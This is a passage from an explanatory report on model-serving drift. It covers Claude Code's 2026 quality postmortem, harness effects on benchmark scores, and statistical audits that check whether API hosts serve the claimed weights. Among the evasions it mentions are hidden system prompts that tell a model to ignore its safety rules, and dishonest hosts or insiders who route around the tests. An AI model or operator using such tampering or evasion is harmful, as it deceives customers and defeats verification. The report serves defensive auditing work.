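Trackers must also keep their own setup fixed. If the client program updates itself, the tracker's operator may blame the servers for a change in the client. A tracker also normally uses one account, so in August 2026 it might have received GPT-5.5-mini either every time or never. A provider that wanted to look good could recognize the same tasks arriving from the same account every day and send them to its best servers.

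Some faults are easier to detect by looking for their symptoms than by tracking an overall score. Suppose the language-switching bug affected 0.25% of sessions and every affected session failed. A success rate of 60% would fall by only 0.15 percentage points, and detecting that drop would take about 1.7 million answers in each period. But if every affected session contained an unexpected switch of language, a search of 1,200 sessions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

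## Claude Code in March and April 2026: the same weights, worse answers

Claude Code is a harness around a Claude model. It assembles each request on the user's side and sends it to Anthropic's API, through which programs reach the model. In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse, and they were again at least partly right. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem published on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes in the harness. Anthropic says its API and its inference layer, the software that runs the model, kept working normally.

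| Change | Dates | Models | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Deliberate and announced |
| Loss of earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Bug |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Deliberate, with unforeseen harm |

### Less reasoning by default

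Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an effort setting controls how much it writes. Claude Code sends this setting with every request. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, the default effort was high, but the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made medium the default.

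Anthropic measured this loss in its tests, thought the time saved was worth it, and told users about the change in a dialog inside the program. Users could switch back with a short command, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff." A small average loss may have hidden a larger one on difficult tasks, which would explain why people doing complex engineering complained most.

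Individual subscribers may have waited longer than other customers for the old default to return. Anthropic dates the reversal to April 7, but the changelog entry for that day, as VentureBeat (2026) describes it, lists business plans, cloud platforms and customers who pay through the API, but not individual subscribers.

### Reasoning that disappeared

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made an edit or ran a command. It also uses *prompt caching*, which means the server stores its results for the conversation so far and processes only the new text. If the user is away long enough, the server deletes the stored results and has to process the whole conversation again when the user returns.

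On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change to make resuming an idle session cheaper and faster. After an hour without activity, Claude Code was meant to send the API a single request to drop all but the latest block of reasoning. Because of a bug, it repeated the request on every later turn. Suppose a session had ten blocks of reasoning before an hour-long break and three more after it. The model should have seen at least blocks 10 to 13, but it saw only block 13. It could still see its edits and commands, but not most of the reasons for them. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning from the current turn.

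The bug also cancelled the intended saving. A server can reuse stored results only while the earlier text stays the same, and deleting reasoning changes that text. Anthropic believes this explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. That may be only part of the explanation, because on the same day Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up their limits faster on weekday mornings. According to VentureBeat, the company expected about 7% of users to reach limits they would otherwise have avoided.

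The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. To trigger the bug, a tester had to leave a session idle for over an hour and then continue it. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers could miss it even when they tried the public version. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

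Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but not when it ran on Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but one known bug is little evidence of how many others the reviewer would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

### A limit of 25 words

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which according to Anthropic helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. When Anthropic released the model on April 16, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and, unless the task required more, final answers to 100 words. This hurt the quality of code, but Anthropic does not explain why. One plausible reason is that a model builds on the text it has already written, so limiting its comments between steps also limits its room to plan.

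Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

The 3% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not name the evaluation, give the number of tasks or say whether it means percentage points. Confirming a three-point drop can take thousands of answers, and picking out one bad result from several evaluations tends to exaggerate the effect. Anthropic also says that the line made answers worse in combination with other prompt changes, so the same line might be harmless in a different prompt.

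### How three changes became one decline

All three changes count as drift, because nobody made them to subvert the model. But Anthropic chose the first knowing it would reduce quality somewhat, did not know about the second, and chose the third believing it was harmless. Users could not see these differences. Someone who kept the default settings got less reasoning in March, and after March 26 also lost earlier reasoning in any session resumed after a long break. A colleague who always chose high effort and never took long breaks might have noticed nothing until mid-April.

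Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions fading novelty as another explanation, but Anthropic's findings show that it cannot be the only one. Fortune (2026) reported that some users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response.

On April 6, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered a detailed complaint on Hacker News. His reply, preserved in *Issue*, a copy of the discussion, explains the lower default effort and an earlier change to the way Claude reasons. The caching bug was already eleven days old, but Cherny did not mention it, presumably because nobody had identified it yet.

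The postmortem is also the company's own account, and Anthropic published no records to support its statement about the API and the inference layer. Anthropic again says that it never "intentionally" degrades its models, yet it lowered the default effort on purpose after its tests showed a small loss. The statement is true only if "models" means the weights and the software that runs them, not the product people use. One participant in the Hacker News discussion reported similar problems with Opus 4.6 in Copilot, a different coding assistant. Changes to Claude Code could not explain those problems, although one person's impression is weak evidence.

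### What one user's logs can prove

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed the complaint that Cherny answered on GitHub on April 2. The full analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from the logs of a single user, referred to as Ben.

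The best evidence in it is the model's ratio of file reads to file edits, which fell from 6.6 in the first two weeks to 2.0 between March 8 and 23. Over the same period, the share of edits to files the model had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. A programmer who stops reading code before changing it will make more mistakes, so these figures fit the complaints well.

They fit the dates in Anthropic's account badly. The ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. It then fell more slowly, to 1.6 by the end of the logs. The user also said on Hacker News that the problem persisted at maximum effort. If so, the lower default was not to blame. The logs end before the length limit was introduced and overlap with the caching bug only in their last week. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*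 (2026) concludes that the reported symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes. The symptoms are similar, but most of this user's decline must have had another cause.

There are several possible explanations. According to Cherny, on February 9 Claude Code began letting Opus 4.6 set the length of its own reasoning. The highest weekly ratio, 21.8, is from late January, before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so it presumably describes an older model. Ben's work had also changed, from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running more than five to ten in early March, spread over ten projects. The published percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first two weeks and about 14,900 in the 16 days from March 8 to 23. A Hacker News commenter suggested that the code might have become harder to work on as it rapidly grew.

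The analysis is weaker where it links the decline to a March change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that the change affected only the display, and the analysis's own estimates suggest that it did not cause the decline, since most of the drop in reasoning length came before it. The median block of reasoning was an estimated 2,200 characters long in early February, 720 in late February and 600 after March 12, when all reasoning was hidden.

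The analysis also reports that a script for catching phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But Ben wrote the script in response to those phrases, so the earlier zero means little unless he also searched the older logs for them. The claim that API requests rose 80-fold from February to March is also unreliable, because many February requests must be missing from the logs. The logs contain 5,608 user prompts for that month but only 1,498 requests, and every prompt needs at least one request.

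Public benchmarks did not provide better evidence. On April 12, BridgeMind, which tests how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6's score on that test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called the model "nerfed." According to VentureBeat, outside researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first run used six tasks and the second used 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single result that nobody had repeated. The first run's two scores, 83.3% and 87.6%, evidently use different measures. The announcement also came after Anthropic had fixed the caching bug and before it added the length limit, so it is poor evidence for either.

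A benchmark that shows no decline can also be misleading. A Hacker News commenter cited an independent tracker that had found no problem with Claude Code. But a tracker that starts a new session for each task would miss the caching bug, however many tasks it ran, because no session would sit idle for an hour.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The effect of a harness is much easier to measure when the same model runs the same tasks in two harnesses. ARC Prize did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 test and published both results on the day the model launched in September 2026. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out.

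ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
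|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points. The higher score also cost less to obtain, at $17,332 against $26,098.

The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Reducing effort from high to medium, as Claude Code did in March, lowered Astra's score by 16.2 points in the Standard harness but only 1.5 in the Provider Adapter, though scores near 100% leave little room for differences. A developer who finds medium effort almost as good as high in one harness therefore cannot assume the same in another.

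OpenAI noticed a similar problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, much as the Claude Code bug discarded Claude's. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and compacting the conversation raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI started by keeping the reasoning, and found that Sol then spent less time thinking before each action and learned better over time. But the published scores combine the two changes, so they do not show how much each contributed. These games also reward a player for remembering earlier discoveries, so discarding the reasoning could do much less harm in ordinary programming.

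Both harnesses are legitimate. The Standard one compares models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures how well Astra does with tools that developers can use. But comparing a score from one with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was between Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness and Sol's 7.8%.

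### What an evaluation has to specify

If Anthropic's account is right, a hash of the weights would have matched throughout March and April, and a reference implementation given the same requests would have reproduced the answers. All three changes altered what Claude Code sent to the model, and the model processed those requests normally.

An evaluation therefore has to record how the harness builds each request as well as which checkpoint answers it. The record should include the harness version, the full system prompt, the available tools, and the rules for keeping, summarizing or deleting earlier text and reasoning. Evaluators should also say whether they tested long and resumed sessions or only fresh ones.

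The record should also include the effort setting and the default for each group of customers. After Astra's launch, OpenAI raised its published ExploitBench score for Sol from 5.5% to 11.5%. According to TNW, the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy.

A harness may also send tasks to another model. According to InfoQ, Reddit users complained that Claude Code passes some tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expect, and that they can see this only in detailed logs. Test results for Opus alone would not apply to those tasks.

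A harness can also make a model more capable than it appeared in a safety evaluation, the opposite of the Claude Code case. An evaluator who tested Astra only in a simple harness could greatly underestimate what customers can do with it. The evaluator should also test it in the strongest harness that customers can easily get.

Anthropic has promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, introduce risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version. These steps should bring the configuration it tests closer to the one it serves. One commenter quoted by InfoQ asked for a notice whenever the system prompt changes. Anthropic has opened an account on X to explain its product decisions, but it has not promised to announce every change.

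## Checking outside hosts from their answers alone

Outsiders could not check Anthropic's and OpenAI's explanations by running the models themselves, because neither company publishes the weights of its main models. The developer of an *open-weight* model does publish its weights, so anyone with enough chips can run a reference copy and compare its answers with a commercial host's. The host does not have to cooperate or even know about the test.

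Users usually sample at temperatures above zero, so even two identical copies of a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The tester therefore has to check whether two sets of answers come from the same probability distribution.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this question into a statistical test. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the reference copy and from the host, using the same settings. If the models match, the host's answers should resemble the reference answers as much as the reference answers resemble each other.

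To measure resemblance, the test uses a *string kernel*, a function that scores how similar two texts are. (It has nothing to do with the kernels that run on chips.) Gao and colleagues' kernel, k, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the two sets is their *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. For a single prompt it is

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

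Here y and y′ are two different answers from the reference, z and z′ are two from the host, and E is the average over all such pairs. If there are several prompts, the tester averages the result over them.

Suppose the reference gives the answers "the cat sat down" and "the cat sat still", while the host gives "the dog ran home" and "the dog ran off". If each word is one token, the two reference answers match in three positions, and so do the two host answers. Each reference answer matches each host answer in one position, the word "the". The MMD is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 4. If the host had answered "the cat sat up" and "the cat sat there", the MMD would have been 3 + 3 − 2 × 3 = 0.

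A *permutation test* then checks whether chance could explain the distance. The tester mixes all the answers together, divides them at random into two new sets, recalculates the MMD and repeats this many times. If the real division gives a larger MMD than almost all the random ones, the models probably differ. Two answers from each side are far too few, because they can be divided into pairs in only three ways, and the real division would give the largest MMD a third of the time by chance. Ten answers from each side can be divided in over 92,000 ways.

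Gao and colleagues first tried the test on known changes to five Llama and Mistral models. They asked the models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and compared the originals with quantized or watermarked versions (watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written). With an average of 10 samples per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. That is arguably an advantage, since 16-bit weights are a common standard and few customers would call using them a substitution.

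The test also detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. This worked even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia passages. Retraining a model to misbehave on one subject may therefore detectably change its answers on other subjects.

### The audit of 31 Llama endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models from one of nine hosts. They accepted an endpoint if its answers matched those from Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. They ran each test ten times with a 1% false alarm rate and failed an endpoint only if at least half the runs found a difference. Eleven endpoints failed, far too many to be due to chance.

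All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, along with three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Together, Azure and Deepinfra passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, as the paper discloses.)

Some of the differences were large. By MMD, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's answers also varied less. In the published examples, where the models continue a reference to a book of interviews, all three of Perplexity's answers give the same publisher and year, while the reference copy's answers differ on both. Using a lower temperature than the customer requested would produce this pattern, but the audit could not establish that Perplexity had done so.

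Only two of the nine hosts disclosed optimizations that could change the answers. Fireworks mentioned reusing stored answers for similar requests, and Together mentioned quantization. Together still passed every test, so a host can quantize some of its models and pass. A larger MMD does not necessarily mean worse answers, since MMD was only moderately correlated with the gap in accuracy on programming problems.

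The audit is more than two years old and covers models that have since been replaced, but later comparisons also found differences between hosts. In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on several hosts. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, found some of the gaps surprising. The largest were on the AIME mathematics competition, which the firm ran 32 times on each host. According to Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Amazon Bedrock scored 6.3 points below the leading host on a science test and about 10% below it on AIME. A different host led each test, so comparing Bedrock with the leader each time probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Durner adds that higher scores appeared later, which would be consistent with someone having fixed a fault.

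### Ranking one answer among a hundred

The MMD test sends the same prompt many times, so a dishonest host could recognize it and answer from an unaltered copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that sends each prompt to the host only once. The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, so they look like ordinary traffic.

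The tester needs a trusted copy of the model, including its logits, and must know the host's sampling settings. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the host and 100 from the trusted copy, then scores all 101. To score an answer, the tester finds each token's rank among the trusted copy's possible next tokens, takes the natural logarithm of each rank and averages the results. An answer containing only top-ranked tokens scores 0. An answer whose five tokens ranked 1, 1, 2, 1 and 5 scores (0 + 0 + 0.69 + 0 + 1.61) / 5 = 0.46.

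If the host runs the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores (the tester breaks ties at random). Over many prompts, the host's ranks should be spread evenly, or *uniformly*. If quantization makes the host choose unlikely tokens more often, too many of its answers will rank near the top.

Zhu and colleagues measure the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

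ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest place, written as a fraction between 0 and 1. With four prompts, places spread evenly over that range (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give 0.02. Places of 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.47.

In the experiments, the simulated host answered some share of requests with a quantized model and the rest with the original. The table shows the power of each test, averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%. Each test used 100 answers from the host.

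| Model | Rank test, 4-bit | MMD, 4-bit | Rank test, 8-bit | MMD, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank test did better than MMD on all three 4-bit models, though only slightly on Llama. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantization. The comparison puts MMD at some disadvantage, since it had 250 answers from each side in Gao and colleagues' simulations. Both tests were much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The rank test's average power was between 0.86 and 0.90 for every such prompt.

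Some evasion is still possible when the test uses ordinary prompts. Zhu and colleagues did not try the test on a host that knew how it worked, and they point out that such a host could use the model it claims to serve for prompts likely to produce unusual scores. An insider who altered the answers to one prompt in 10,000 would probably also escape detection, since 100 random prompts have only about a 1% chance of including an affected prompt.

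Zhu and colleagues also tested real hosts. Both methods found clear differences in Llama-3.2-3B at Nebius and Novita, but not in Gemma-2-9B at Nebius. Their results differed for Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service, where MMD found a difference in every trial and the rank test found one in 18.8%. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every later character by one position, so MMD's kernel, which compares texts position by position, found few matches. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD found a difference in 21.1% of trials.

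In the same experiments, an honest change of hardware caused false alarms more often than the intended 5% of the time. When the same model ran on two types of Nvidia GPU, the rank test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and MMD in 8% to 14%. A verifier who ran either test once therefore could not rely on the 5% rate. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a host as different only if more than half the trials find a difference.

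### Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K2 hosts

Developers of open-weight models have a reason to check hosts, since customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, found that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently when other companies hosted it, and published a test that anyone can run. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the test as a way to choose a host by performance as well as by price and speed. Moonshot also sells access to the Kimi models, so it benefits if competing hosts do badly.

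The test covers *tool calls*, the structured messages a model writes to have other software do something, such as run a search. According to EvalScope, a testing toolkit that includes an adapted version, the test sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the results with those of Moonshot's own service. It measures whether the host's model calls a tool for the same prompts as Moonshot's does and whether the calls have a valid format.

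The agreement on when to call a tool is an *F1 score*, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, and recall is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24% give an F1 of 83.57%. These figures come from vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, in which a developer describes trying to reproduce Moonshot's results with the open-source vLLM software. On the test's 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. The developer's first attempt produced only 248, of which 218 were valid.

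The developer traced the failures to three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its answer, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only those settings that a model's software explicitly declares, and Kimi's did not declare this one.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and Kimi's prompt template then printed the list's programming code in the prompt.
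- vLLM's software for reading tool calls rejected some whose identifiers were slightly wrong. The model had often copied the wrong format from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service avoids this by correcting old identifiers before the model sees them.

After the Kimi team corrected the template, the number of attempted calls rose to 1,325, close to the official total, and 1,007 of them were valid. In many of the remaining errors, the model called a tool that was not available for that request. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the tokens the model can choose. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

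None of these faults altered the weights. A host could also load Moonshot's exact checkpoint, run it without mistakes and still score worse than the official service because it lacked the Enforcer. The comparison measures how closely a host matches the official service but does not show whether the host is running Moonshot's model.

A similarity score also needs a baseline. In *Comparing Kimi K2 0905 API Providers*, the host Novita AI advertises a similarity of 96.82% for its version of Kimi K2. To interpret that number, a customer would need to know how closely two runs of Moonshot's own service agree, since sampling can change a close decision about whether to call a tool. If two official runs agreed 97% of the time, 96.82% would be excellent, and a host at 90% would have a real but modest problem.

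Moonshot AI later expanded the test to six checks, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which it published with its Kimi K2.6 model. The checks cover sampling settings, image reading, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The official service scored 98.4 on AIME 2025 and 91.0 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. Moonshot promises a public leaderboard of hosts, but the post includes no results for any host. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so few customers will repeat it often.

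### Faults, quantization and unexplained differences

The best-documented causes are faults and wrong settings, including vLLM's errors with Kimi's prompts and the missing space at Hugging Face. Moonshot AI also blames incorrect sampling settings for a significant share of the poor benchmark scores that users reported for K2 Thinking, and its service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. The company later found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts, but did not publish a breakdown of the causes.

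Quantization is an obvious possible explanation because it saves money. Gao et al. and Zhu et al. showed that their tests can detect 4-bit models in the laboratory, but neither group showed that any host that failed was using a 4-bit model. The differences at the 11 Llama endpoints, and the later ones at Nebius and Novita, remain unexplained.

A tester could narrow down the causes by building several reference copies of the model, for example one with 4-bit weights, one with a lower temperature and one with a faulty prompt template. If the host's answers differ from the original's but match the 4-bit copy's, quantization is the leading explanation. The match doesn't prove it, because another change might produce similar answers, and the host may have used a quantization method that the tester did not try.

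### Following a closed model over time

Only the developer and its partners can run a reference copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, but an outsider can record a service's answers today and compare them with its answers next month. The MMD test works for this too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the test every hour would cost about $146 a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for the paper's own method.

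It is so cheap because it sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in return. Some services also report the *log probabilities* of the likeliest tokens, meaning the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them. These vary slightly from one request to the next because of numerical noise, so the method averages them over many requests and calculates

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i before and after a suspected change, and n is the number of tokens. In experiments on small open models, this often detected a single step of fine-tuning.

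Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Endpoints run by OpenAI and xAI had one suspected change in a combined 9.7 years of observation. The other hosts together had 36 in about 33 years, roughly ten times the rate. The closed models in this sample therefore seem more stable, at least in their first token. A change that only made long answers shorter could have gone unnoticed.

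The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At another host, Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a harmless change in how the software converts tokens to text. The other changes could have come from new weights, new chips or new software.

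Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosts, reported log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed B3IT, a method that needs only the answers. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost equal probabilities.

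At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model can break such a tie. Suppose two tokens have equal logits, so each appears half the time, and an update raises one logit by 0.05. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises only from 50% to 51.2%. At temperature 0.01, the difference becomes 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, and the probability rises to 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. The update would not be detectable at that temperature using a prompt with a clear favorite, because the model would choose the same token before and after.

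The tester finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Rounding makes exact ties between the top tokens common, though in theory they should almost never happen. When there is a tie, the numerical noise described earlier determines which token the model outputs. The tester records 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later sends each input three more times. If prompts that used to give two answers now give only one, the model or something around it has probably changed.

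Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was at Together, whose public changelog confirmed that on January 29 the company began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two others, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. The causes of the other five are unknown. Hourly monitoring would have cost about 52 cents a year per endpoint.

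That price partly reflects the choice of inexpensive models, so the trial is less informative about the most expensive closed ones. The method fails if a service hides the beginning of the model's output, as Amazon Bedrock did with the reasoning of the gpt-oss models. It could also raise a false alarm if a host improved its service by switching on batch-invariant kernels, because every border input would then produce the same token each time at temperature zero.

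This kind of monitoring also compares a service only with its own earlier answers. If someone had tampered with a closed model before the first measurement, the altered answers would become the baseline. A safety evaluator could reduce this risk by recording border inputs during the evaluation and publishing the results after release. But evaluators often test a pre-release version with different safeguards, so the public service might fail the comparison from its first day for legitimate reasons.

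## Replaying answers against a trusted copy of the model

Tests that compare whole sets of answers need many samples, because two copies of the same model can choose different words at random. Most of that randomness disappears if the provider samples with a random seed that the verifier knows. The verifier can then work out which token an honest provider should have chosen at each position. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues built a test on this idea called Token-DiFR, for "token divergence from reference".

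### How Token-DiFR scores a token

The provider generates its answer one token at a time. The verifier instead feeds the prompt and the finished answer together into its reference implementation and gets the logits for every position in a single pass. The chip can process all the tokens in parallel, so this pass often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does.

The verifier then repeats the provider's sampling step, which in most serving software adds random noise zᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, to each logit ℓᵢ and picks the token with the highest score:

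sᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · zᵢ

This is called the *Gumbel-Max* rule because the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution. With this noise, the rule picks each token with exactly the probability set by its logit and the temperature. With a shared seed, both parties add the same noise.

Token-DiFR measures how far the provider's token falls below the verifier's own choice:

margin = s(verifier's token) − s(provider's token)

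Both scores come from the verifier's calculation. If the tokens match, the margin is zero.

Suppose T is 1 and the verifier's logits for tokens A and B are 4.00 and 6.00. The seed gives A noise of 1.20 and B noise of −0.85, so their scores are 5.20 and 5.15 and the verifier would pick A. An honest provider with a different chip calculates B's score as 5.21 instead of 5.15 and picks B. The margin is 5.20 − 5.15 = 0.05. A provider running the wrong model might instead pick a token that the verifier scored at 2.90. That margin is 2.30, far more than rounding would normally produce.

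The verifier averages the margins over a batch of tokens. If an honest provider has one margin of 0.05 in every 100 tokens, its average is 0.0005. If the wrong model has five margins of 2.30 in every 100, its average is 0.115, which is 230 times as large. The verifier also caps each margin so that one extreme value cannot dominate the average. It gives the maximum margin to any token that its top-k or top-p setting would have excluded.

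### What the test detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in each of nine configurations, with up to 512 tokens per answer. They report a total of about a million tokens per configuration, although their tables show between 380,000 and 810,000.

The reference configuration ran vLLM in bf16 on one Nvidia H200 chip at temperature 1.0. Four legitimate variants used four H200s, one A100, four A100s, or HuggingFace's software in place of vLLM. Four wrong configurations each changed one thing: 4-bit weights, an FP8 KV cache, a temperature of 1.1, or a different seed. The researchers also simulated a sampling bug that picked 1% of tokens uniformly at random from the top 2 or the top 32 candidates.

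Over 98% of tokens matched the verifier's choice in most of the honest configurations. But 92% to 93% also matched when the provider used 4-bit weights, and 76% to 85% matched with the wrong seed, because a model is often nearly certain of the next token. A single matching token is therefore almost no evidence of honesty, so the verifier has to check many tokens.

The researchers summarize detection with the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a batch from a wrong configuration gets a higher score than a batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. They also report a stricter version that counts only false positive rates below 1%. The table gives both versions (ordinary, then strict) for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models:

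| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.978 / 0.792 | 0.832 / 0.537 | 0.528 / 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.999 / 0.977 | 0.922 / 0.587 | 0.556 / 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 0.718 | 0.624 / 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.930 | 0.702 / 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.769 / 0.498 |

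The test detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, about the length of one answer. Detecting an FP8 KV cache typically takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The strict AUC figures, which cover only false positive rates below 1%, are the better guide for a verifier who can tolerate few false alarms. If the researchers scaled them in the usual way, a strict AUC of 0.718 means that the test catches only about 44% of batches from an FP8 KV cache, averaged over that range.

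Even a 1% false alarm rate is far too high for continuous checking. The earlier example, which allowed one false alarm a year, required a rate of about 1 in 730,000, and these experiments are too small to measure a rate that low. Half of the tokens went into training the detectors, which leaves about 100 separate batches of 3,000 tokens for testing each configuration of this model.

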